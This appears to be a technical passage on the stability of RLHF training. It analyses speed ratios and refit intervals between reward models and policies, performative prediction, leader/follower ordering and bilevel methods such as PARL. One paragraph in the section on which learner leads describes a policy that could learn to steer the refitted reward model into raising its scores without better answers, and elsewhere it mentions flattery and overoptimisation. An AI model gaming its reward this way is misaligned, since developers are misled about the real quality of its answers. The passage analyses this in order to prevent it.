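$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -r & -0.5r \end{pmatrix}$$

The sum of its eigenvalues is $1 - 0.5r$ and their product is $0.5r$. For two variables, both eigenvalues have negative real parts exactly when the sum is negative and the product is positive. The product is always positive here, so the pair is stable when $r$ exceeds 2.

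| Ratio $r$ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.25 \pm 0.66i$ | Growing oscillation |
| 2 | $\pm i$ | Oscillation of constant size |
| 4 | $-0.5 \pm 1.32i$ | Damped oscillation |
| 8 | $-1.5 \pm 1.32i$ | Strongly damped oscillation |
| 20 | $-1.30$ and $-7.70$ | No oscillation |
| 100 | $-1.04$ and $-47.96$ | No oscillation |

The policy's deviation grows at rate 1 when the reward model is frozen, and the reward model approaches its best response at rate $0.5r$ when the policy is frozen. The threshold is the value of $r$ at which these rates are equal, and the pair settles when the reward model's rate is higher.

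Making the policy the fast learner ($r$ below 1) cannot help at any ratio, because the sum of the eigenvalues is then at least 0.5. With the reward model frozen, any departure from $x = -y$ grows, so the policy has no stable best response to settle at, and a faster policy moves away sooner.

Past the threshold, raising the ratio makes the slowest-decaying part of the error decay faster, but by less and less. Its decay rate peaks at 2.4 at a ratio of about 11.7, where the oscillation disappears. At higher ratios the rate falls back towards 1, the rate of the reduced system. Ratios just below the threshold are hard to recognise in a short run because the oscillation grows slowly. At $r = 1.9$, each full swing is only about 17% larger than the one before.

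### A guaranteed ratio without solving the system

Example A is linear and has two variables, so its eigenvalues are easy to find. For nonlinear systems, Saberi's thesis derives a sufficient ratio from separate facts about the two simpler systems. Saberi and Khalil (1984) brought the result to a wider audience in *Quadratic-type Lyapunov functions for singularly perturbed systems*.

The method uses Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities that are zero at a fixed point, positive elsewhere and falling along every path. Let $V(x)$ be such a function for the reduced system and $W(x,y)$ one for the boundary-layer system. Write $\psi$ for a measure of the slow learner's distance from the fixed point and $\phi$ for a measure of the gap between $y$ and its best response. If $g$ does not itself change with $\varepsilon$, the conditions are

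$$\nabla V\cdot f(x,h(x)) \le -\alpha_1\psi^2, \qquad \nabla_y W\cdot g(x,y) \le -\alpha_2\phi^2$$

$$\nabla V\cdot\big[f(x,y)-f(x,h(x))\big] \le \beta_1\psi\phi, \qquad \nabla_x W\cdot f(x,y) \le \gamma\phi^2 + \beta_2\psi\phi$$

The upper pair says that each learner heads home when the other cooperates, and the lower pair limits how much they disturb each other. Under these conditions the fixed point is stable for every $\varepsilon$ below

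$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{\alpha_1\alpha_2}{\alpha_1\gamma + \beta_1\beta_2}$$

For example A, take $V = \tfrac12x^2$ and $W = \tfrac12(y+2x)^2$, with $\psi = |x|$ and $\phi = |y+2x|$.

| Constant | What it measures | Example A |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1$ | The policy's pull towards the fixed point when the reward model keeps up | 1 |
| $\alpha_2$ | The reward model's pull towards its best response at equal speeds | 0.5 |
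| $\beta_1$ | How strongly the reward model's gap pushes the policy off course | 1 |
| $\beta_2$ | How much the policy's distance from the fixed point widens the gap, by moving the best response | 2 |
| $\gamma$ | How much the gap widens itself, by misdirecting the policy | 2 |

The bound is $0.5/(2+2) = 0.125$, which guarantees stability at ratios above 8, although the true threshold is 2. Stronger pulls raise the permitted $\varepsilon$ and stronger disturbances lower it, so a developer could lower the required ratio by weakening either learner's effect on the other.

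The proof combines the two functions into a weighted sum, $(1-d)V + dW$, and shows that the sum falls over time. The weight $d = \beta_1/(\beta_1+\beta_2)$, which is one third in example A, gives the largest bound. With other weights, the proof can guarantee that the system returns to the fixed point from a larger set of starting points, but it requires a higher speed ratio.

Much of the slack in the bound comes from ignoring signs. The inequalities treat each learner's disturbance of the other as harmful, but in example A the two disturbances cancel exactly when $d$ is one third. Keeping the signs in the same weighted sum gives a proof of stability for ratios above 4.

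*Contraction based stabilization of nonlinear singularly perturbed systems* (Rayguru and Kar, 2015) includes a nonlinear control problem where stability is guaranteed for $\varepsilon$ below about 0.43, which is a speed ratio above about 2.3. In a simulation at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, outside that range, the variables still approach the neighbourhood of the fixed point. Failing the condition therefore doesn't prove that a system is unstable.

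They propose an alternative that gives up the threshold. If each simpler system is contracting, meaning that any two of its paths approach each other exponentially, the fast learner's gap shrinks to at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\chi\,v}{\lambda}$$

where $v$ is the greatest speed at which the best response moves, $\lambda$ is the fast learner's rate of contraction, and $\chi$ is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. This is the familiar lag, target speed divided by tracking speed, for a much wider class of systems. The bound assumes that the pair stays in a region where $v$ is finite. Example A at equal speeds shows why that matters, because both of its simpler systems contract and the pair still spirals out of any region.

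### When a finite ratio exists at all

Fiez and Ratliff (2020) give an exact answer for zero-sum games in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*. They study gradient descent-ascent, a basic method for adversarial training. One player adjusts $x$ to lower an objective $F(x,y)$ while the other adjusts $y$ to raise it, each following its own gradient. The player who raises $F$ learns $r$ times as fast.

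At a strict local minmax point, $y$ is a strict local maximum of $F$ for the current $x$, and $x$ is a strict local minimum of $F$ when $y$ moves to the corresponding local maximum for each nearby $x$. The slow player acts as a leader who anticipates the fast player's reply. Fiez and Ratliff prove that a point where both gradients are zero is stable at every ratio above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local minmax point, except in degenerate cases where certain matrices of second derivatives are singular. Earlier work had proved the corresponding result only in the limit of an infinite ratio.

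Example A belongs to this class. Its two equations are gradient descent-ascent on

$$F(x,y) = -\tfrac12x^2 - xy - \tfrac14y^2$$

For any $x$, the best $y$ is $-2x$. Substituting this gives $F = \tfrac12x^2$, which has its minimum at zero. Fiez and Ratliff's four-variable example consists of this pair, up to a constant factor, and a second pair that is stable at every ratio, so its threshold is also 2.

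Fiez and Ratliff find the threshold by following the eigenvalues as the ratio changes. An equilibrium can lose stability only when an eigenvalue reaches the imaginary axis. Complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, so some pair then sums to zero. Fiez and Ratliff build a matrix whose eigenvalues are all such pairwise sums and find the ratios where its determinant is zero. The largest positive ratio among these is the threshold, and if there is none, the equilibrium is stable at every ratio. In example A, the relevant sum is $1 - 0.5r$, which is zero at $r = 2$. For a neural network, the same calculation would need the second derivatives of the objective at an equilibrium that training has not yet reached, and the matrix would be far too large to build.

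A large enough ratio also makes unwanted equilibria unstable. Fiez and Ratliff construct a game with a point that is stable at equal speeds even though one of the maximizing player's variables is at a local minimum of the objective, held there by the other player's reactions. The point becomes unstable when the ratio exceeds 2. They prove that every point that is stable at equal speeds but is not a strict local minmax becomes unstable above some finite ratio. Their formula may give a higher ratio than necessary.

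Actual training takes discrete steps, which add an upper limit. If the eigenvalues of the continuous system are $\lambda_i$, the slow player's step $\eta$ must satisfy

$$\eta < \min_i \frac{-2\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda_i)}{|\lambda_i|^2}$$

In example A, the largest permitted policy step is 0.50 at a ratio of 4 and 0.75 at a ratio of 8. It peaks at 0.83 at a ratio near 11.7, then falls to 0.26 at 20 and 0.04 at 100. The reward model's step is $r$ times as long as the policy's, so beyond the peak it would overshoot its best response unless the developer shortened both steps. Too high a ratio therefore makes the policy learn slowly.

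Fiez and Ratliff prove that, with noisy gradients, the players converge locally when both share one sequence of shrinking steps and the fast player multiplies its step by a constant above the threshold. The ratio between their steps is then fixed, rather than growing as in Borkar's analysis, but the result holds only near the equilibrium, in a neighbourhood that may be very small. It doesn't rule out limit cycles, closed loops that the players could circle indefinitely without coming near an equilibrium.

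Ordinary RLHF is not a zero-sum game, because the policy is trained to raise the reward model's score while the reward model is trained to lower its error on labels. Fiez and Ratliff expect much of their method to extend to other games, but their equivalence with minmax points doesn't carry over as it stands. The singular perturbation argument still applies. If the reduced system and the boundary-layer system are both exponentially stable, some finite ratio of speeds is enough.

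### Example B: a reward model that waits between refits

Both learners in example A update continuously, but in periodic RLHF the reward model stays fixed for $K$ policy updates and then jumps. The next example, also only an illustration, shows how these pauses can destabilise a pair of learners that would otherwise be stable at any speed ratio.

Let $p$ and $m$ be the deviations of the policy and the reward model from their fixed point. The policy's best response to the reward model is $p = am$, and the reward model's best response to the policy is $m = -bp$. The slopes $a$ and $b$ are positive, so when the policy deviates, the reward model's best response favors a deviation in the opposite direction. The product $g = ab$ is the loop gain. If $g = 3$, a policy that deviates by 1 leads to a reward model whose optimal policy deviates by $-3$.

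Each policy update covers 1% of the remaining distance to the best response. After $K$ updates, a fraction $q = 0.99^K$ of that distance remains. A round starts with a full refit, $m = -bp_k$, which moves the policy's target to $-3p_k$. The policy then ends the round at

$$p_{k+1} = q\,p_k + (1-q)(-3p_k) = \big[q - 3(1-q)\big]\,p_k$$

The number in square brackets is the multiplier per round. It works like the factor $1-\eta$ in the answer-length example, so the pair settles if this multiplier lies between $-1$ and 1.

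| Refit interval $K$ | Multiplier per round | Behaviour | Policy updates until the deviation stays below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | Smooth | 113 |
| 10 | 0.62 | Smooth | 100 |
| 28 | 0.02 | Smooth | 56 |
| 29 | −0.01 | Damped oscillation | 58 |
| 50 | −0.58 | Damped oscillation | 450 |
| 68 | −0.98 | Damped oscillation | 15,912 |
| 69 | −1.0006 | Growing oscillation | Never |
| 100 | −1.54 | Growing oscillation | Never |

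The last column counts whole rounds. The pair converges smoothly up to $K = 28$, converges with shrinking oscillations from 29 to 68, and fails to converge from 69 onward. An interval just inside the stable range is too slow to be useful in practice, because at $K = 68$ the pair needs almost 16,000 policy updates to settle.

The policy converges fastest here with a refit every $K = 28$ updates, rather than after every update. At that interval, the policy is moving toward a target beyond the fixed point, and the refit happens just as it passes the fixed point. A developer would need to know the gain in advance to time this, and the model leaves out label noise and overoptimisation. The finding that generalises better is that refitting too late slows convergence more than refitting too early. An interval of 10 takes about twice as long as the best one, and an interval of 50 takes eight times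 as long.

The limits of 28 and 68 depend on the 1% step, but the underlying condition does not. The multiplier stays above $-1$ when

$$1 - q < \frac{2}{1+g}$$

where $1-q$ is the share of the way to its best response that the policy covers between refits. With a gain of 3, the policy must cover less than half. With a gain of 10 it must cover less than 18%, which allows at most 19 updates at 1% each. With a gain of 1.5 it may cover almost 80%, or 160 updates. Below a gain of 1, every interval is stable.

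If both learners moved continuously, with $\dot p = -p + am$ and $\dot m = r(-m - bp)$, the eigenvalues would have sum $-(1+r)$ and product $4r$, so the pair would be stable at every ratio. The growing swings in the table come entirely from the policy moving toward an outdated target for too long.

### Letting the policy converge in every round

At the other extreme, the policy trains to convergence before each refit, so $q$ is zero and the multiplier is $-3$. A deviation of 1 becomes $-3$, then 9, then $-27$. Refitting more thoroughly wouldn't help, because both learners already respond perfectly to each other.

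Moving the reward model only part of the way does help. Suppose that each refit covers a fraction $s$ of the distance to the reward model's best response, while the policy still converges fully. The reward model then follows

$$m_{k+1} = (1-s)\,m_k - 3s\,m_k = (1-4s)\,m_k$$

This converges for $s$ below one half. The multiplier is 0.6 at $s = 0.1$, zero at 0.25, and $-0.6$ at 0.4. At 0.6 it is $-1.4$, so the swings grow. The limit is again $2/(1+g)$, so this loop is equally stable whichever learner takes the partial steps. Both learners can also take partial steps. If they cover the same fraction of their distance in each round, the loop is stable for any fraction below about 73%.

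Partial steps work only because the slopes have opposite signs. Suppose a policy's habit instead makes the reward model favour that habit more, perhaps because annotators come to regard it as normal. With a gain of $+3$, the policy's multiplier is $q + 3(1-q)$, which exceeds 1 at every interval. Partial reward-model steps also fail, with a multiplier of $1 + 2s$. The deviation grows without oscillating. No choice of speeds prevents this, so a developer would have to weaken the feedback.

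Full alternation has a close counterpart outside RLHF. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the data they predict. For example, a bank that judges an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains on the new data, and its new model changes borrowers' behaviour again. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated retraining "repeated risk minimisation" and ask when it reaches a model that is optimal for the data it produces.

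In RLHF terms, the model is the reward model and the data are comparisons of answers from the policy that it trains. Three constants matter, written here with different letters from theirs because $\varepsilon$ already denotes a speed ratio. The sensitivity $\kappa$ is the greatest shift in the data per unit change in the model's parameters, measured by the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness $L$ limits how fast the loss's gradient changes with the parameters or the data. The strong convexity $\mu$ is the loss's minimum curvature. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most $\kappa L/\mu$, so retraining converges if

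$$\kappa < \frac{\mu}{L}$$

Example B fits this framework if the reward model learns a single number by minimising squared error, $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. Then $L = \mu = 1$. When the policy is allowed to converge, the average of $z$ changes by $-3$ for each unit increase in $\theta$, so $\kappa = 3$. The theorem's factor equals the size of the multiplier, and both give the same condition for full alternation, a gain below 1.

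Without the curvature condition, retraining can fail to converge however small the sensitivity. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample with a linear loss, $Ly\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1 and the data sit at $y = \kappa\theta$. The minimum is always at the end of the interval on the opposite side from the current model, so retraining alternates between 1 and −1. The Bradley-Terry loss also has little curvature when score gaps are large. Weight decay restores some curvature but makes the reward model less responsive. In example B, a penalty of $\tfrac12w\theta^2$ reduces the gain to $3/(1+w)$, so $w$ must exceed 2 to bring the gain below 1, and the reward model then learns less than a third of the change in the labels.

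For neural networks, the curvature condition on the parameters usually fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem so that the data depend on the model's predictions rather than its parameters. This suits RLHF, because the policy depends on the reward model only through its scores.

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on credit records from 18,357 people, with simulated applicants who altered three of ten features to look safer. Full retraining converged within a few rounds at low sensitivity and diverged at high sensitivity. In a version with two features, the failing runs oscillated. Taking one gradient step per round was slower but also converged at low sensitivity, even though none of the sensitivity values tested met the theorem's condition for such steps. The condition is therefore conservative, as is Saberi's bound.

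The test also doesn't account for the sign of the feedback. A gain of 3 fails whether the slopes have the same sign or opposite signs, but partial steps can make the loop converge only when the signs are opposite. The analysis of small gradient steps requires a stricter condition, $\kappa < \mu/(L+\mu)$, and Perdomo and colleagues leave open whether the difference is real or an artefact of their proof. In the one-variable case with squared error, it is an artefact, because sufficiently small steps converge whenever full retraining does.

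*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the condition loosens to $\kappa < \mu/((1-\alpha)L)$ if a fixed share $\alpha$ of the data does not respond to the model. In example B, mixing in unchanging comparisons reduces the gain to $3(1-\alpha)$, so full alternation becomes stable once they make up more than two thirds of the data. The reward model would then learn much less about the current policy. There is also a limit to how much reusing data from earlier rounds can help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) constructs a problem on which no weighted combination of past datasets shrinks the error faster than by a factor of $\kappa L/(2\mu)$ per round. If the guaranteed factor for ordinary retraining is 0.5, the best possible factor on that problem is 0.25.

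With a limited number of labels, the sensitivity limit for full retraining halves to $\kappa < \mu/(2L)$, and retraining is guaranteed only to reach a neighbourhood of the stable point. The required sample size grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, so the guarantee can't be applied directly to language. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data. A policy that continues training from its previous state breaks this assumption unless it converges fully, because otherwise its answers also depend on earlier reward models.

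### What a real run would have to measure

To apply example A, a developer needs two rates in the same unit, such as change per policy update. The first is how quickly a small difference between two copies of the policy grows when both train on the same frozen reward model. The second is how quickly the reward model's scores settle as it trains on fresh labels with the policy held fixed. If the difference shrinks, the policy does not run away and example A's threshold does not apply. If it grows, the reward model has to settle faster than the difference grows. It also has to penalise the habit strongly enough to reverse that growth, however fast it settles.

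Example B requires the gain, its sign, and how far the policy moves towards its best response between refits, as a share of the full distance. The direct way to measure these is to branch off a copy of the run, train the policy to convergence on a frozen reward model, refit the reward model on the resulting answers, and train to convergence again. Suppose average answer length rises by 10 words in the first round and falls by 30 in the second. The gain is then 3, and the two changes have opposite signs. This method takes two long training runs, and the copies may overoptimise badly.

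A cheaper estimate uses ordinary rounds. If successive changes in answer length have a ratio $M$, then solving the multiplier equation for the gain gives

$$g = \frac{q - M}{1-q}$$

A change of 10 words followed by a change of −6 words gives $M = -6/10 = -0.6$. If the policy covers 40% of the distance in each round, $q$ is 0.6 and the gain is 3. Label noise can easily obscure such a ratio, so the estimate needs several rounds and many labels. The developer also needs at least one long run on a frozen reward model to estimate $q$.

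Both examples follow a single habit near a fixed point. A language model has many habits, each possibly with its own gain, and whether the whole run settles depends on the least stable one. If the developer tracks answer length but flattery is the unstable habit, the measured gain will be too low. The gain can also rise during training, as the policy starts producing answers on which small changes to the reward model have large effects, so a refit interval that was safe at the start may later be too long.

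## Deciding which learner should be the slower one

The relative speed of a reward model and a policy affects whether they settle and determines which of them can take the other's reaction into account. An algorithm for the slow learner can predict how the fast learner will adjust and use that prediction to steer it, while the fast learner only reacts to the slow learner's current state.

In game theory, the slow learner is the leader of a Stackelberg game and the fast learner is the follower. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best choice given that the follower will then play its best response. Either learner can lead, so the same pair can have two such equilibria, and one may be better than the other.

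### Who leads in strategic classification

In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) study a decision-maker who trains a predictive model and a population of agents who change their behaviour to get more favourable predictions. In one of their examples, the model is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write emails that get past it. If it retrains every few hours and spammers adapt only once a week, their success depends on the retrained filter, so they do best to write emails that make the filter lenient once it has trained on them.

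Time runs in epochs. The slower side makes one update at the start of each epoch, and the faster side then makes $\tau$ updates. Zrnic and colleagues prove a convergence result for each order of play, assuming that both sides have unique best responses:

- **A slow decision-maker leads.** In each epoch it deploys a slightly perturbed model, waits for the agents to adapt, measures its loss and moves accordingly. It needs no formula for the agents' reaction, because the measured loss already includes it. If the loss after the reaction is a convex function of the model, the average excess loss over $T$ epochs shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ for large $\tau$.
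- **A fast decision-maker follows.** It trains to its best response between the agents' updates. The agents' average loss then approaches its value at the equilibrium where they lead, provided that they learn from the results they get after the model has reacted.

A very large $\tau$ is not always necessary. If the agents use gradient descent on a well-behaved loss and start each epoch where they ended the last one, a fixed number of updates per epoch preserves the decision-maker's rate.

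Both sides can benefit when the agents lead, as a special case of the linear regression result shows. Suppose a regression predicts an outcome from one feature with mean 0 and variance 1, the true coefficient is 1, and there is no noise. Agents can shift their feature by up to 2 to raise the outcomes predicted for them. The decision-maker's loss is half the mean squared error, and the agents' gain is the average rise in their predicted outcomes.

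| Who anticipates | Agents' shift | Fitted coefficient | Decision-maker's loss | Agents' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Agents | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the agents shift by $\mu$, the best coefficient is $1/(1+\mu^2)$, so their gain is $\mu/(1+\mu^2)$, which is largest at $\mu = 1$. Agents who lead therefore stop at half their limit, because a larger shift would lower the coefficient enough to reduce their gain. The smaller shift also benefits the decision-maker. Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides do strictly better with the agents leading whenever the limit on the shift exceeds 1, and equally well under either order otherwise.

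For logistic regression where only agents with negative labels shift their features, it has been proved that neither the learner nor the agents do worse when the agents lead. In simulations with 50,000 epochs of 200 fast updates and a limit of 2, both sides did clearly better with the agents leading than with the learner leading when 10% or 50% of the cases were positive. The two equilibria coincided when 90% were positive. With a limit of 1, they coincided at every share of positive cases tested.

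The table's last row, derived from the same formulas, shows that the benefit comes from anticipation, not slowness itself. If the agents treat the coefficient as fixed, a larger shift always looks better to them, so they reach the limit however slowly they move.

### Leading without anticipating

A reward model is the leader if it stays frozen while the policy trains on it to convergence, and the follower if it refits fully after every policy update. Ordinary RLHF makes little use of the leader's position in either case. In offline RLHF, the developer fits the reward model without considering how the policy will change in response. In an online loop with a fast reward model, the policy is the leader, but its gradient treats the current scores as fixed. With ordinary gradients, the ratio of the two learning speeds affects a fixed point's stability but not its location.

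To see what an ordinary gradient leaves out, let a slow learner with parameters $x$ minimise $F(x,y)$ while the fast learner stays at its best response $y^*(x)$. The full derivative of the slow learner's objective is

$$\frac{d}{dx}F(x,y^*(x)) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x} + \left(\frac{dy^*}{dx}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient, and the second is the effect of the fast learner's reaction. In a zero-sum game the fast learner maximises the same $F$, so $\partial F/\partial y$ is zero at a smooth best response and the second term disappears. The slow learner can then follow the ordinary gradient and still account for the reaction without calculating it. In example A, the ordinary gradient at $y = -2x$ is $-x - y = x$, which is also the derivative of the reduced objective $\tfrac12x^2$.

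In RLHF the learners have different objectives, so the second term generally remains. Suppose the reward model is slow and minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on answers from the policy that it produces. For one prompt, write $\ell_\phi(y_1,y_2)$ for the expected loss on a pair of answers and $\pi^*_\phi$ for the policy's KL-regularised best response. The objective is

$$\Phi(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi^*_\phi}\big[\ell_\phi(y_1,y_2)\big]$$

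The parameters $\phi$ appear twice, in the loss and in the distribution of answers. Because $\pi^*_\phi$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_\phi/\beta}$, differentiating both gives

$$\nabla\Phi(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi\ell_\phi\big] + \frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_\phi(y_1,y_2),\ \nabla_\phi r_\phi(y_1)+\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y_2)\big)$$

An ordinary refit follows only the first term, because it treats the collected comparisons as fixed data. The covariance measures how a change in the rewards would move the policy towards answers with higher or lower loss. It has a factor of $1/\beta$, so omitting it matters more when the KL penalty is weak and lets the policy react strongly.

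The update for a slow policy also omits a term, the effect of the policy's answers on the next reward model, but here the omission is a safeguard. A policy that followed the full derivative, including this term, would learn to produce answers that raise the refitted reward model's scores, whether or not the answers are better. Zrnic and colleagues cite a similar case in which drivers for a ride-sharing platform coordinated to log off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logged back on. A developer could create the same incentive by accident, for example by choosing between branches of a training run according to the score that each receives from its own refitted reward model.

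### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. In this setting, a slow reward model can follow its full derivative with little computation. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) look for the reward function whose optimal policy makes the expert's recorded actions most likely. This is a bilevel problem because the reward model's objective depends on the policy that solves an inner problem.

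The inner problem adds a bonus for the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, and this bonus makes the optimal policy unique. For reward parameters $\phi$, the full derivative of the discounted log-likelihood is

$$\nabla L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\phi r_\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\phi r_\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

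where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time $t$, $\pi_\phi$ is the optimal policy for the current reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to later steps. The update raises the reward for what the expert did and lowers it for what the policy does. It needs no derivative of the policy, because the likelihood problem has an equivalent zero-sum form: the policy maximises its reward plus entropy, and the reward model minimises the policy's advantage over the expert.

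Earlier methods usually trained the policy to convergence before each reward update. Zeng and colleagues use a single loop instead:

1. Evaluate the current policy under the current reward.
2. Improve the policy by one step.
3. Sample one trajectory from the expert's data and one from the new policy.
4. Move the reward parameters along the difference between the two reward gradients.

The policy and the reward model are updated equally often, but the policy is the faster learner. With a fixed reward, each policy step shrinks the error in its value estimates by a factor of $\gamma$. The reward model's step size is $\alpha_0/K^\sigma$, where $K$ is the planned number of iterations and $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1, so longer runs use smaller reward steps. If each reward update moves the parameters by at most $d$, the proof bounds the policy's lasting value error by a multiple of $d/(1-\gamma)$,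 which equals $100d$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

Over $K$ iterations, the average policy error falls like $K^{-1}+K^{-\sigma}$ and the average squared gradient of the likelihood falls like $K^{-\sigma}+K^{-1+\sigma}+K^{-1}$. A larger $\sigma$ lets the policy track the reward more closely but slows the reward model down. The best compromise is $\sigma = \tfrac12$, where both fall like $K^{-1/2}$. With this choice and 10,000 iterations, the reward step is $\alpha_0/100$ and the bound on the average squared gradient is of order 0.01, compared with order 0.1 when $\sigma$ is 0.25 or 0.75.

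In general, this guarantee concerns stationary points, where the gradient is zero, and a stationary point may not be the best reward function. But if the reward is a linear combination of fixed features, the problem is concave, so every stationary point is a global optimum.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, using one expert trajectory per task and averaging over six random seeds. On a two-legged walking task, the version whose reward depends on states and actions scored 4,505, compared with 4,464 for the best competing method and 5,344 for the expert. The advantage was larger when they transferred a learned reward to an ant-like robot with disabled legs, where a policy trained on that reward scored 188, compared with 156 for the best competitor and 320 with the true reward.

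The theory assumes exact policy evaluation, but the experiments use a few steps of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm instead. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, note that this practical version has no convergence guarantee. Their single-loop algorithm estimates the value function one step at a time, using different step sizes for this estimate and the reward model. For very wide two-layer neural networks, they prove that the algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of a globally optimal reward after a number of steps of order $\epsilon^{-8}$, which is $10^8$ at $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants.

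Finding the full derivative for a slow reward model takes extra computation in RLHF that isn't needed in inverse reinforcement learning. RLHF's preference labels compare the policy's own answers, whereas an expert's demonstrations stay the same whatever the policy does.

### Restoring the missing term

In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) formulate RLHF as a bilevel problem in which the reward model's data come from the policy's best response. They argue that existing methods fit the reward model to the wrong objective because they ignore this dependence. Their algorithm, A-PARL, adds the missing term to the reward model's gradient.

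The closed-form policy used above is not available in most reinforcement learning problems, so Chakraborty and colleagues obtain the policy's reaction from its optimality condition. At the best response $\theta^*(\phi)$, the gradient of the policy's objective $V$ is zero. It must stay zero when $\phi$ changes, which gives

$$\nabla_\phi\theta^* = -\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}V\,\big(\nabla^2_\theta V\big)^{-1}$$

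The matrix to be inverted is the Hessian, which contains all second derivatives of $V$ with respect to the policy's parameters. For a policy with a billion parameters, it would have $10^{18}$ entries. A-PARL also uses a nested loop, with $K$ policy steps before each reward update.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient falls like $1/T$ over $T$ reward updates, where $T$ does not include the policy steps inside each update. They assume access to exact gradients and second derivatives, a unique optimal policy, and the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be small only close to the optimum.

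The experiments with A-PARL used one simulated walking task and two manipulation tasks, opening a door and pressing a button. None of them used a language model. Simulated teachers supplied the preferences and sometimes made mistakes. A-PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing preference-based methods. In the door task, after 500,000 environment steps, its policy opened the door while a competing method's policy got stuck.

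Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the Hessian by training two policies. The ordinary policy $\pi$ maximises the reward. The second, $\pi_w$, maximises the reward minus a small multiple $w$ of the reward model's objective $f$, here its loss on the labels, so it leans towards answers with lower loss. The reward model then descends along

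$$\nabla_\phi f(\phi,\pi_w) + \frac1w\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi]\Big)$$

The difference between the two policies' reward gradients shows how changing the rewards would affect the loss through the policy. As $w$ shrinks, the expression approaches the full derivative, but dividing by a small $w$ amplifies sampling noise.

All learners update in one loop, with the smallest steps for the reward model, larger ones for the policy, and the largest for the value estimates that guide the policy. Zeng and colleagues prove convergence in two settings:

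| Entropy bonus | Reward step | Policy step | Squared gradient falls like | At a million iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fades to zero | $k^{-9/10}$ | $k^{-1/2}$ | $k^{-1/10}$ | 0.25 |
| Fixed | $k^{-2/3}$ | $k^{-1/2}$ | $k^{-1/3}$ | 0.01 |

The last column omits constants and logarithms. The second setting is closer to RLHF because a fixed entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a reference policy that picks all actions with equal probability.

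One experiment shows that an ordinary gradient can lead far from the optimum. A designer places a goal on a 10 by 10 grid, and a policy learns to walk there. The designer wants the goal near the centre but cares more that the policy tends to move down and right. The goal's position affects the second aim only through the policy, so the ordinary gradient ignores that effect and pulls the goal to the centre. The full derivative leads to the true optimum, the bottom right corner.

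In the other experiment, a language model learned to write tweets with positive sentiment. A rule-based sentiment scorer supplied the preference labels, always choosing the tweet with the higher score. Both the language model and the reward model were four-layer transformers. Zeng and colleagues compared their method with standard offline RLHF and with a version that alternates ordinary reward-model and policy updates after every labelled pair. Their method reached a better sentiment score than either, though they show only a learning curve and give no final figures. The comparison with alternating updates is more informative because both methods keep refitting on the current policy's answers. But the test used very small models and noiseless labels, and their method has to train a second policy.

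### The case for each order

A slow reward model gives the policy a stable target, and one round of labels can support many policy updates. If the reward model's updates also follow its full derivative, they can account for how the policy will exploit it. This requires a policy that gets close to its best response without overoptimising, which is hard when the reward model is flawed. A fast policy also doesn't help when a habit reinforces itself, as in example A.

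The full derivative is only as good as the objective behind it, and low loss on the policy's own answers is a doubtful goal. Suppose a prompt has one good answer and one bad one, the reference policy gives each half of the time, and $\beta = 1$. The labeller always prefers the good answer and picks at random between identical ones. Ordinary refits keep widening the score gap $\Delta$ between the two answers, so the policy moves towards giving only the good answer. The reward model's loss on the policy's own answers is then high, because it has to predict coin flips:

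| Score gap $\Delta$ | Share of good answers | Loss on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.57 |
| Very large | Nearly 100% | 0.69 |

A reward model that follows its full derivative stops at a gap of about 1.2. The policy then gives the bad answer 23% of the time, which keeps the comparisons easy to predict. This example is invented, and the same kind of objective improved results in the robot and tweet experiments. *PARL*'s general formulation also allows other objectives. A developer who wants the reward model to lead would do better to judge it by the measured quality of the policy's answers than by the reward model's loss on those answers.

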